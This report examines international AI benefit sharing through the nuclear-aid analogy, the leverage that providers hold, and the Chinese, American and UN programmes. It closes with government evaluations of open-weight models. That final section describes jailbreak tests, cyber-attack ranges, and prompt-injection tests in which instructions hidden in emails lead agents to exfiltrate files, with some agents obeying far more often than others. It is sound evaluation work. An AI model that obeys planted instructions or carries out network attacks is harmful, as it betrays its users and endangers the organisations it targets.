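*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of benefit a provider can share. The first is the resources for making AI, such as computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. The second is access to finished systems, through applications, hosted models or downloads. The third is the proceeds, for instance a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

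Which benefits to share depends on the motive for sharing them. Computing power and technical training suit a country that wants to develop and regulate AI for itself. Applications for health or farming, and money for workers who lose their jobs to automation, serve economic growth. A provider with geopolitical aims will prefer benefits it can attach conditions to. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access conditional on joining international safety agreements. Recipients would accept common standards and exchange information on risks. Monitoring and evaluation would verify that they developed AI safely, and a country that left the agreement would lose the access tied to it. The details would need negotiation, possibly in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

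Dennis and colleagues also explain why the offer might fail. Markets may spread AI without any agreement. In January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT. A government has little reason to accept restrictions in exchange for something its citizens can already buy. Sharing technology with a country close behind the leaders could also encourage it to join a race it would otherwise avoid.

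*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who formerly worked at OpenAI, sets out the most complete bargain. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments. Each member would regulate the most advanced AI on its territory to prevent catastrophes. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. These could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated capacity for running them, training and cash. All members would cooperate to keep high-risk systems from non-members, partly through export controls on chips.

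Inspectors employed by a central organisation would verify compliance, as would members reviewing one another and the intelligence services and diplomats of powerful members. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and loss of access to advanced chips and software. The main weakness O'Keefe sees in this penalty is that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had already received. He wants benefits generous enough to attract members yet "robust to their defection", but does not say how to achieve both.

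*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford working paper, starts from the needs of developing countries. It combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with training, and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Recipients would enjoy the benefits "under conditions of safety". The paper's published summary mentions prerequisites that recipients should meet, but no inspector and no penalty for breach.

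Wiaterek and Snoeij, who helped write the framework, had already warned in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that such schemes may strengthen the countries that run them. Their example is global health, where developing countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. A club of advanced states also has an awkward nuclear precedent. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, according to one of the works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

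### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) provides evidence against the nuclear bargain, drawn from more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. The relationship held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that civilian assistance from the United States before the 1979 revolution indirectly helped Iran's later weapons programme. The United States had supplied Iran with a research reactor, enriched uranium and shielded rooms in which technicians can separate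 plutonium.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar result for the IAEA itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Countries that received the Agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons activity. Fuel-cycle help is the Agency's assistance most closely related to weapons, so the result is less worrying for a programme that trains hospital staff in radiotherapy.

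*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a published exchange in which four researchers replied to Fuhrmann. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, published a book the same year that links the spread of weapons to a much narrower class of transfers, those of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. The difference matters for any bargain because a supplier can withhold a short list of dangerous items and share the rest, but if the danger lies in nuclear knowledge generally, every course and research reactor adds to it.

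Neither correlation proves that aid caused the weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek aid. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 secretly want nuclear weapons. Eight of those 10 obtain aid, as do 18 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want weapons start a programme, whether or not they receive aid. Programmes therefore begin in four of the 26 aided countries (15 per cent) and one of the 74 unaided countries (just over 1 per cent). Aid appears to increase the risk elevenfold even though it has no effect.

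Sweden's government planned its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found that suppliers of nuclear aid favoured allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that a wish to prevent proliferation explained little of their choice. A country with a powerful enemy may therefore attract aid and want a bomb for the same reason, which can make aid look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can adjust their statistics for visible threats, but not for a plan that a government kept secret. If suppliers turn away the applicants they most suspect, however, aid will look safer than it is.

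Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined power reactors instead of cooperation agreements. His data have one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25 per cent for countries without one. When reactors under construction are included, the chance is higher for countries with an energy programme, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent. The latter two percentages amount to about four starts in 780 observations and eleven in 5,418, so a single case can noticeably change them. One of the four is Iran, where reactor construction had stopped by the time the weapons programme began.

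Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and also better able to build bombs. After allowing for this, Miller estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. The 40 per cent figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So were the results of all nine of his main models, seven of which pointed to a reduction in risk. To reduce the chance that the weapons plan came first, he also compared weapons activity with the presence of reactors a year earlier, though Sweden's plan was much older than a year. With only about 15 starts of weapons activity in the data, the study is good evidence against a very large effect but cannot exclude a moderate one.

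Nuclear energy programmes also made little clear difference to whether countries seeking nuclear weapons acquired them. Of the countries that sought weapons from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired them, as did three of the eight without one. If North Korea, a disputed case, is counted as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and 29 per cent without, but with only 17 countries that gap could easily be due to chance.

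Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than 20 countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor, while Miller excluded research reactors. Training and research equipment give a country skills it keeps after the supplier leaves, whereas a power station needs fuel and parts for decades, which the supplier can withhold.

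### How suppliers used their leverage

When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. In the 1970s Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy and relied on American fuel for its planned reactors. When the United States objected to Taiwan's nuclear activities in 1977, most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on the matter argued for accepting the American demands because Washington controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, which Canada supported. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though the possible loss of American military protection was also a major factor.

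The United States kept enriched uranium cheap so that countries would choose reactors that depended on American fuel and came with American inspections. Sweden chose these reactors because they cost less to run, and this choice made it much harder for the country to build a bomb. The cheap fuel reduced a security risk by extending American influence.

Nuclear energy programmes also made weapons work harder to hide. Miller compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments of countries with an energy programme and 52 per cent of assessments of countries without one. But they overestimated it in 48 per cent and 15 per cent respectively, so an energy programme made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions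 in 29 per cent of years with an energy programme and 9 per cent of years without one.

Several countries built nuclear weapons anyway. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons work, so they had little reason to stop. A threat to cut off supplies works only if the recipient believes the supplier will carry it out after a breach, and only then.

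### What carries over to AI

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz, who collects these objections from 43 works, replies that comparing the technologies can be useful even where they differ, because it shows which nuclear methods will not work for AI. The differences that matter for exchanging access for restraint are those that determine whether a provider can detect a breach and respond to it.

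Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and compare a country's stocks with its records, but they have no equivalent checks for open-weight models, which run on private machines that outsiders cannot observe. Small enrichment plants pose a similar problem because a moderately skilled country can build one in secret. Building one still takes years of specialised work, however, whereas downloading a model may take hours. A reactor also uses up its fuel, so the supplier can refuse later deliveries, while a downloaded model needs no resupply.

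A simple calculation shows how these features combine. Let B be the yearly value of an AI resource to a recipient beyond the best alternative it could obtain, r the share of that value which the provider can withdraw, q the probability that the provider detects a breach and acts on it, and C the yearly cost of keeping the promise. Leaving aside reputation and later years, the recipient gains by complying only if

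qrB > C.

Suppose B is 10, q is 0.5 and C is 3. With a hosted model, r is 1, so a country that breaches the agreement has an expected loss of 5 and does better by complying. With downloaded weights, r is 0, so the expected loss is 0 and the threat does not deter a breach. The hosted bargain also fails if a free model from elsewhere offers most of the same value, for example by reducing B to 4. The expected loss then falls to 2, which is less than C. O'Keefe acknowledged that his scheme would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside the scheme. Chinese open-weight models already weaken it, since an expelled country can download them.

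| Resource | Can the provider check how the recipient uses it? | What can the provider withdraw after a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, for comparison | Yes, through inspections and records | The next delivery |
| Downloaded model weights | No | Only later versions |
| Hosted model | Largely, through usage records | All access, at once |
| Compute in the provider's data centre | Partly; records show the amount of use better than its purpose | All access, at once |
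| Chips delivered to the recipient | Inspectors can count them, but their use is hard to see | Repairs, software updates and replacements |
| Training | Attendance, but not later use of the skills | Future courses |
| Money in instalments | Partly, through audits | Later payments |

O'Keefe mentions devices built into chips that could block certain uses after export, which would make delivered chips more like hosted compute. He calls the idea speculative, and nobody yet knows how well such devices would withstand tampering by a determined government.

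The recipient's commitments would also differ for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains governments, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from criminals and other private users. Most developing countries have no leading AI laboratory, so a promise not to build the most advanced models would require little sacrifice and add little security. They could contribute more by investigating cybercrime, reporting AI incidents, securing the data centres on their territory and stopping the resale of restricted chips. Other governments can at least partly verify each of these measures, though poor countries may need help to carry them out.

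Hosted access and rented compute are therefore best suited to a bargain, provided they are clearly better than what the recipient could get elsewhere. They also leave the recipient most exposed. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider could break its promise after a country had come to rely on the benefits, leaving that country worse off, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal gives other governments reason to take the warning seriously. An agreement could limit the danger by listing the breaches that justify a cut-off, having an independent body establish the facts, as the IAEA does in the nuclear system, and guaranteeing hospitals and other essential services time to change supplier. Open weights and training cannot support such a bargain, because the provider has almost no hold over the recipient after giving them away. The provider therefore has to judge beforehand whether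 they will help defenders more than attackers.

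## What providers have promised and delivered

The AI programmes that governments have launched are looser than the bargains researchers propose. A provider usually announces a gift or a sale, names a purpose and leaves the recipient to use it. The resulting plans, speeches and project records are evidence of what the provider intended, what terms it set and sometimes what arrived, but not of the effects. An attendance list proves that an official spent a week in Shanghai, but not that the official's ministry handles intrusions better afterwards. Providers also choose which projects to write up, so their accounts are unlikely to include failures such as an idle data centre. China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, has published a collection of international AI projects three years running, and according to Xinhua the 2026 edition features ten "compelling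 stories".

### China's plans and pledges

China first set out its offer at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted its proposed resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, on 1 July 2024. According to Yao (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, 143 countries sponsored or supported the resolution. That September the Chinese government published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, in which it promised developing countries ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is broader, but it consists mainly of recommendations to all countries and does not specify how much China will supply.

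Chinese officials describe the security purpose of these programmes in general terms. Opening a training workshop in May 2025, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke of growing "deficits in peace, development, security and governance" (Ma, 2025, *Developing AI for Good and for All*). In a document submitted to a UN commission that November, China asked countries to give development and security equal weight (China, 2025). Neither text identifies a threat that a particular course or machine should reduce, so an evaluator would not know what to measure.

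Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was more specific. Besides the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system for 30 countries, he promised AI "application cooperation centres" with six groups of countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026) lists the groups as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Xi gave no budget or staff numbers for the centres. Yao records that a forum of China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had already released a plan for such a centre.

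On the day of the speech, the planning ministry and other departments issued their AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The Chinese text, which the business news outlet Yicai published in full, is about two pages long. The ministry says it will provide developing countries with computing services, work with other countries on multilingual datasets and encourage the sharing of general-purpose models and software tools. In the security section, the ministry proposes to share information about cyber threats, cooperate in emergencies and prevent the misuse of AI.

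The plan contains no amounts, deadlines or list of eligible countries. Its word for the computing services, *puhui*, means roughly "inclusive" or "within everyone's reach", which leaves open whether users will pay. A government in Africa could not budget from this text. The security heading is more promising in one respect, because sharing warnings about attacks costs little and other countries can check whether the warnings arrive.

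### Training places and trained people

Training is the easiest of the July promises to compare with an earlier record. A May 2025 workshop at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 37 representatives of 35 developing countries, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). The next workshop in the series, in Shanghai that October, had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao. A third course, run by different Chinese bodies in April 2026, had 21 participants from 12 countries, according to *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026).

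Together these courses trained 96 people in twelve months. The pledge of 5,000 places over five years works out at 1,000 a year, roughly ten times as many. At an average of 32 participants, China would need to run about 31 such courses a year. That is feasible for a large government, but it is far more than the three on record for those twelve months.

The count of 96 is incomplete. Several Chinese ministries train foreign officials, and the World Internet Conference (2026) mentions further special courses since the start of 2026. The Foreign Ministry called its October 2025 workshop the third in its series, but China may still have met its target of ten for that year, because other ministries' courses may also count. Some courses could also appear in two providers' records. In the UN's *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, an official thanks the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province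 and Zhejiang University for supporting a course for Africa and Asia-Pacific, which both China and the UN could list as their own.

The number of places is a poor measure of how much training a provider delivers. The May 2025 workshop gave 37 participants six days each, or 222 participant-days in total. The April 2026 course gave 21 participants fifteen days each, or 315 participant-days. Counting places makes the workshop look larger, although the course delivered over 40 per cent more training. Xi did not say how long a "training opportunity" lasts, so China could meet the target with short seminars.

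The October 2025 programme also shows how loosely training and security can be connected. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) presents it as carrying out both the UN resolution and China's 2024 plan. Yao lists the topics as inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial applications and education, with visits to research institutes and companies. An official may learn something useful about risk from such a week. But the list did not include cyber defence or the investigation of AI-assisted crime, which would bear most directly on other countries' safety.

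### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, the Chinese government proposed a permanent institution to carry this work forward, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among them. Caixin Global reported that Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon were also founders and that WAICO operates outside the UN system.

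Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, according to Yicai. That autumn, WAICO had signatories and a headquarters city but no record yet of providing services to its members.

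The stated aims of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) combine development and security. According to the ministry's summary, the agreement commits the organisation to a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction for AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds wider access to AI technologies and services. Neither account mentions a budget, an inspectorate or a penalty for a member that misuses what it receives. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the planning ministry's eight-point plan the new body's "to-do list", although the plan does not name WAICO. If that is right, the organisation's list of tasks has no amounts or dates.

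Prospective recipients have made more concrete requests. In Shanghai, the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, called for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global, while his Thai counterpart, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted to use AI against online fraud and human trafficking. The Thai request could give WAICO a security task with measurable results, since police can count the scam operations they close and the money they recover for victims.

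### American programmes: from donations to exports

In September 2024, two months after the Chinese resolution, the US State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies pledged more than $100 million for training, local datasets, and access to models and computing credits. China offers much of the same support, but most of the money in the US partnership was private, and each company decided what to give.

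The dollar total is hard to interpret because a company that gives away cloud credits can value them at the price it charges customers, which may be far above what the service costs to run. For example, a company might donate credits with a list price of $1 million that would cost it $400,000 to provide if recipients used them all. If recipients use only half before the credits expire, the company can announce a gift of $1 million, while its cost is $200,000 and the recipients obtain services with a list price of $500,000. All three figures are correct, so anyone recording what was delivered should specify which one they are using.

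President Trump's administration made exports central to its AI policy. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. They also name the countries they want to supply. The government can support them with loans, guarantees, investment, political risk insurance and technical assistance. The companies must still comply with American export controls.

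The order's stated security purpose is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". That purpose serves the provider's own national security. A recipient may benefit from the package's security measures, such as protection for its models and data, but the order does not measure success by reductions in cybercrime or misuse. A data centre that displaces a Chinese competitor would meet the stated aim even if the recipient's police still could not trace ransomware gangs.

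American officials extended the programme at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' own AI companies in the American packages, and a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would send technically skilled volunteers to help people use the systems. The volunteers would help with the staff shortages that equipment deals often leave. Because they also support an export programme, the same volunteer may both teach users and provide after-sales help.

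A separate American initiative, Pax Silica, brings allies and partners together on AI supply chains. Its members include India and the Philippines (Ng and Chan 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press). It offers them a place in an industrial network, which can be worth more than a donation but is open only to members.

### The United Nations and smaller donors

The United Nations has the widest membership of any provider but very little money for AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American proposal on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It adopted the Chinese resolution in July. Both passed without a vote and urge help for developing countries, but neither requires governments to pay for it. Both apply only to civilian AI, so they give no direct mandate for work on military AI, one of the international dangers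 that providers mention when they speak of common security.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in September 2024, led to a new scientific panel of 40 experts and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, as Yao records. The panel's assessments are closer to a public good than most of what richer countries offer, but turning them into rules or working defences takes money and staff that the panel does not provide.

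The Compact also asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. He proposed a global fund and, at the New Delhi summit, gave a target of $3 billion. Five months later in Shanghai, he said the UN would soon put forward a specific proposal, according to Caixin Global, so the fund did not yet exist in July 2026. More than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI capacity, which can share courses and expertise in the meantime.

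Even if donors met the target, the fund would be small. Brazil alone plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, according to Yao. *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, put worldwide AI-related investment at close to $1 trillion for 2026. The $3 billion would be about 0.3 per cent of that. Split among 100 countries, it would give each a one-time sum of $30 million, which could pay for an incident-response team for years but would cover little of the cost of a modern data centre.

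Gill suggested that the UN could, more cheaply, help developing countries that have built data centres share what they learned about budgets, technology, suppliers and consultants, so that the next government does not have to rely on a salesman's estimate. A guide based on their experience would cost little, and it could improve security if it also covered backups, access controls and the terms on which a supplier may end a contract.

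European governments and private foundations have funded more limited programmes. Britain announced AI for Development at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This £80 million collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation, the United States and African partners supports research and skills, mainly in Africa. France and a group of foundations and companies launched Current AI in February 2025 with $400 million committed and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It funds AI in the public interest, including open datasets and tools, but not only for developing countries. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

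These donors mostly present their work as development, health or responsible AI. Any security benefit is indirect, for instance if a clinic with better records notices an outbreak sooner. The same applies to Bhashini, the language programme within India's national AI effort, which covers 22 Indian languages. India built it for its own citizens, but several of the languages are also spoken in neighbouring countries, so developers in Bangladesh, Nepal or Sri Lanka can use any data India publishes. A Tamil or Bengali dataset that makes fraud warnings easier to understand can also make the fraud more convincing.

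### Gifts, loans and sales

Provider governments tend to list very different transactions under one heading. Yao's chapter on China's AI public goods includes Tencent's plan to invest more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia, Alibaba's second data centre in Dubai and Huawei's cloud work for Thai government agencies. These projects may be useful to the countries concerned, but they are commercial, and Saudi Arabia does not need Chinese aid. American officials avoid this confusion by calling their programme an export programme, although they too present it as a benefit to partner countries.

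Zimbabwe's supercomputer is a clearer case of a gift. China donated the machine, which stands at the University of Zimbabwe in Harare, so it counts as delivered, but it still costs money to run. For example, a machine that draws 200 kilowatts around the clock uses about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, which at 12 cents each comes to $210,000 before cooling, repairs and salaries. A useful record of delivery would therefore show how many hours the machine ran and who used it, which Liu and Xu do not report.

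A loan on easy terms is partly a gift. Suppose a development bank lends $10 million without interest and the borrower repays it all after ten years. With future money discounted at 5 per cent a year, the repayment is worth

10 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 6.1

million dollars today. The gift is the remaining $3.9 million, although the bank may announce the full ten. At a market rate of interest the gift element falls to nothing. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in Africa. Raxio must repay the money, and its customers pay for the computing.

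Some projects combine several kinds of help. A joint China-Laos centre supported LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text and released in September 2025, and the two governments are also cooperating on computing infrastructure and training. The model's release is documented, but an outsider would need the contracts to find out who paid for the chips, who owns the model and whether Laos owes anything, and so how much China gave.

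| Provider | Resource | Promised amount | Conditions | Confirmed delivery | Stated security purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Training | 5,000 places over five years from July 2026 | None announced | 96 people on three courses before the pledge | "Common security"; control of AI risks |
| China | Computing, data and models under the July 2026 plan | No amounts or dates | None announced | No figures in the plan | Sharing threat information; preventing misuse |
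| China | Supercomputer in Zimbabwe | One machine | Terms not public | Machine donated | Zimbabwe's own AI security, according to Liu and Xu |
| WAICO | Cooperation and wider access to AI | No amount | Joining the agreement | 38 founding members; ratification by China | Safe and fair development of AI |
| United States and companies | Models, credits, training and data under the 2024 partnership | Over $100 million | Each company sets its own | Pledges announced | Safe and trustworthy AI |
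| United States | Export of complete AI systems | No fixed total | American technology; compliance with export controls | Creation of the programme | Less dependence on adversaries' AI |
| United Nations | Proposed AI fund | $3 billion target | Not yet settled | No fund as of July 2026 | Mainly a narrower AI divide |
| Britain and partners | AI for Development | £80 million | Terms of each grant | Funding announced | Responsible AI |
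| France and partners | Current AI | $400 million at launch | Work in the public interest | Funding announced | Trustworthy AI |

The promised amounts cannot be added up, since they mix cash, credits at list price and classroom places. The public record contains the least information about the conditions attached. Yao recommends that China not require partners to cut ties with other countries' technology or adopt a particular political system, but this is advice to the Chinese government and does not show what a loan agreement or cloud contract contains. The American order does state an important condition, which is that a country accepting the full package takes American technology at every level.

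### Who can take it back

Several parties may be able to withdraw the same resource. In an American export package, the cloud company can close an account, the lender can stop paying out a loan, and the US government can change the export rules. A recipient that trusts the company still has to consider the lender and the government.

Buying a "sovereign" system reduces this exposure but does not remove it. The Cambodian company ByteDC offers government departments and banks a cloud service that runs on Huawei's software. It keeps the data in Cambodia but depends on Huawei for later versions of the software. Malaysia's Skyvast Cloud uses Chinese chips and downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Yao. Skyvast can keep using the models whatever DeepSeek does, but it will eventually need new chips.

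Elections can disrupt grants, just as disputes can. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration paused most American foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID as an independent aid agency. Recipients had not broken any promise. A UN fund would spread this risk among many donors, though each could still stop contributing.

The Shanghai conference gave developing countries no right to future open models. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Xinhua, 2026) encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and calls on governments to respect companies' choices. In DigiChina's forum that month, Arcesati could not tell whether talk of Chinese controls came from concern about unsafe models or a wish to keep know-how in China.

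The Chinese government proposed draft controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

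The draft's rules would be lightest for the kind of access that leaves recipients of Chinese AI most dependent on the supplier. They cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A health ministry that sends questions to a model in China could carry on as before, and the company could still cut it off. If the ministry wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers, to protect patient records or guard against being cut off, the supplier would need permission.

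Licensing could also reduce a shared risk by letting an office hold back a model that gives criminals much more help than defenders. The same office could refuse to license a harmless model to put pressure on a foreign government. Simplified licensing would make such a refusal less likely but not impossible. Refusing a licence would not affect models that countries have already downloaded.

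## Tests of open models: what a free download adds to defence and to attack

A licensing office that wants to hold back dangerous models has to know how much each one would help attackers. Government laboratories and private researchers estimate this by giving a model attack tasks and comparing its results with those of models already in circulation. The tests can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not how many more people will try, and the break-even condition for a gift depends on that number. Few of the tests measure how much the model helps defenders.

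Much of the public evidence on Chinese open-weight models comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI usually downloads the published weights and runs them on servers it controls, so its results apply to the model a recipient would download, not to the service the Chinese company sells online.

### How the tests work

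ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws, from a simple crash to full control over what code runs, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A cyber range tests a whole attack instead of a single step. In The Last Ones, a range that AISI uses, the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and works through 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

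To test safeguards, CAISI sends a model 30 openly malicious requests and repeats them with publicly known jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. It records how often the model complies and how much relevant detail it gives. The biology test also measures compliance and detail, but not accuracy, so a model that confidently gave wrong answers would look dangerous even though its answers would mislead anyone who followed them.

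Hijacking endangers the model's own user. Many offices use agents that read and act on email. CAISI explains that an outsider can hide instructions in a message, hoping the agent will obey them and send out confidential files. To test for this, CAISI plants such instructions in a simulated office's emails, calendar and documents and counts how often the agent carries them out. To test for political bias, it asks questions on sensitive subjects and measures what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers repeat.

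CAISI combines capability scores with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

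### Results for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. According to GovConExec, DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow planted instructions. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

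Later evaluations covered Moonshot's Kimi models and the GLM models of Z.ai, another Beijing company. Cybench and CTF-Archive in the table below are collections of hacking puzzles, and gpt-oss is an American open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Open model | Test | Score | Other models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5 74%; gpt-oss 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5 74%; gpt-oss 50% |
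| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CTF-Archive | 32% | GPT-5.5 71%; Claude Opus 4.6 46% |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CTF-Archive | 39% | GPT-5.5 71%; Claude Opus 4.8 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | ExploitBench | 21% | Claude Mythos Preview 57%; GPT-5.5 41% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ExploitBench | 32% | GLM-5.2 24% |

GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one ExploitBench run and 24 per cent in another, so differences of a few points mean little. The last row comes from a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control over the code in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

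The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. They stressed that the test range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path for the attacker. A bank would be much harder to break into than the range, but a district hospital with old software and no security staff might not be. Such hospitals are common in the countries that AI donors want to help.

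Open models have advanced since then. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. On three new ranges with stronger defences, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

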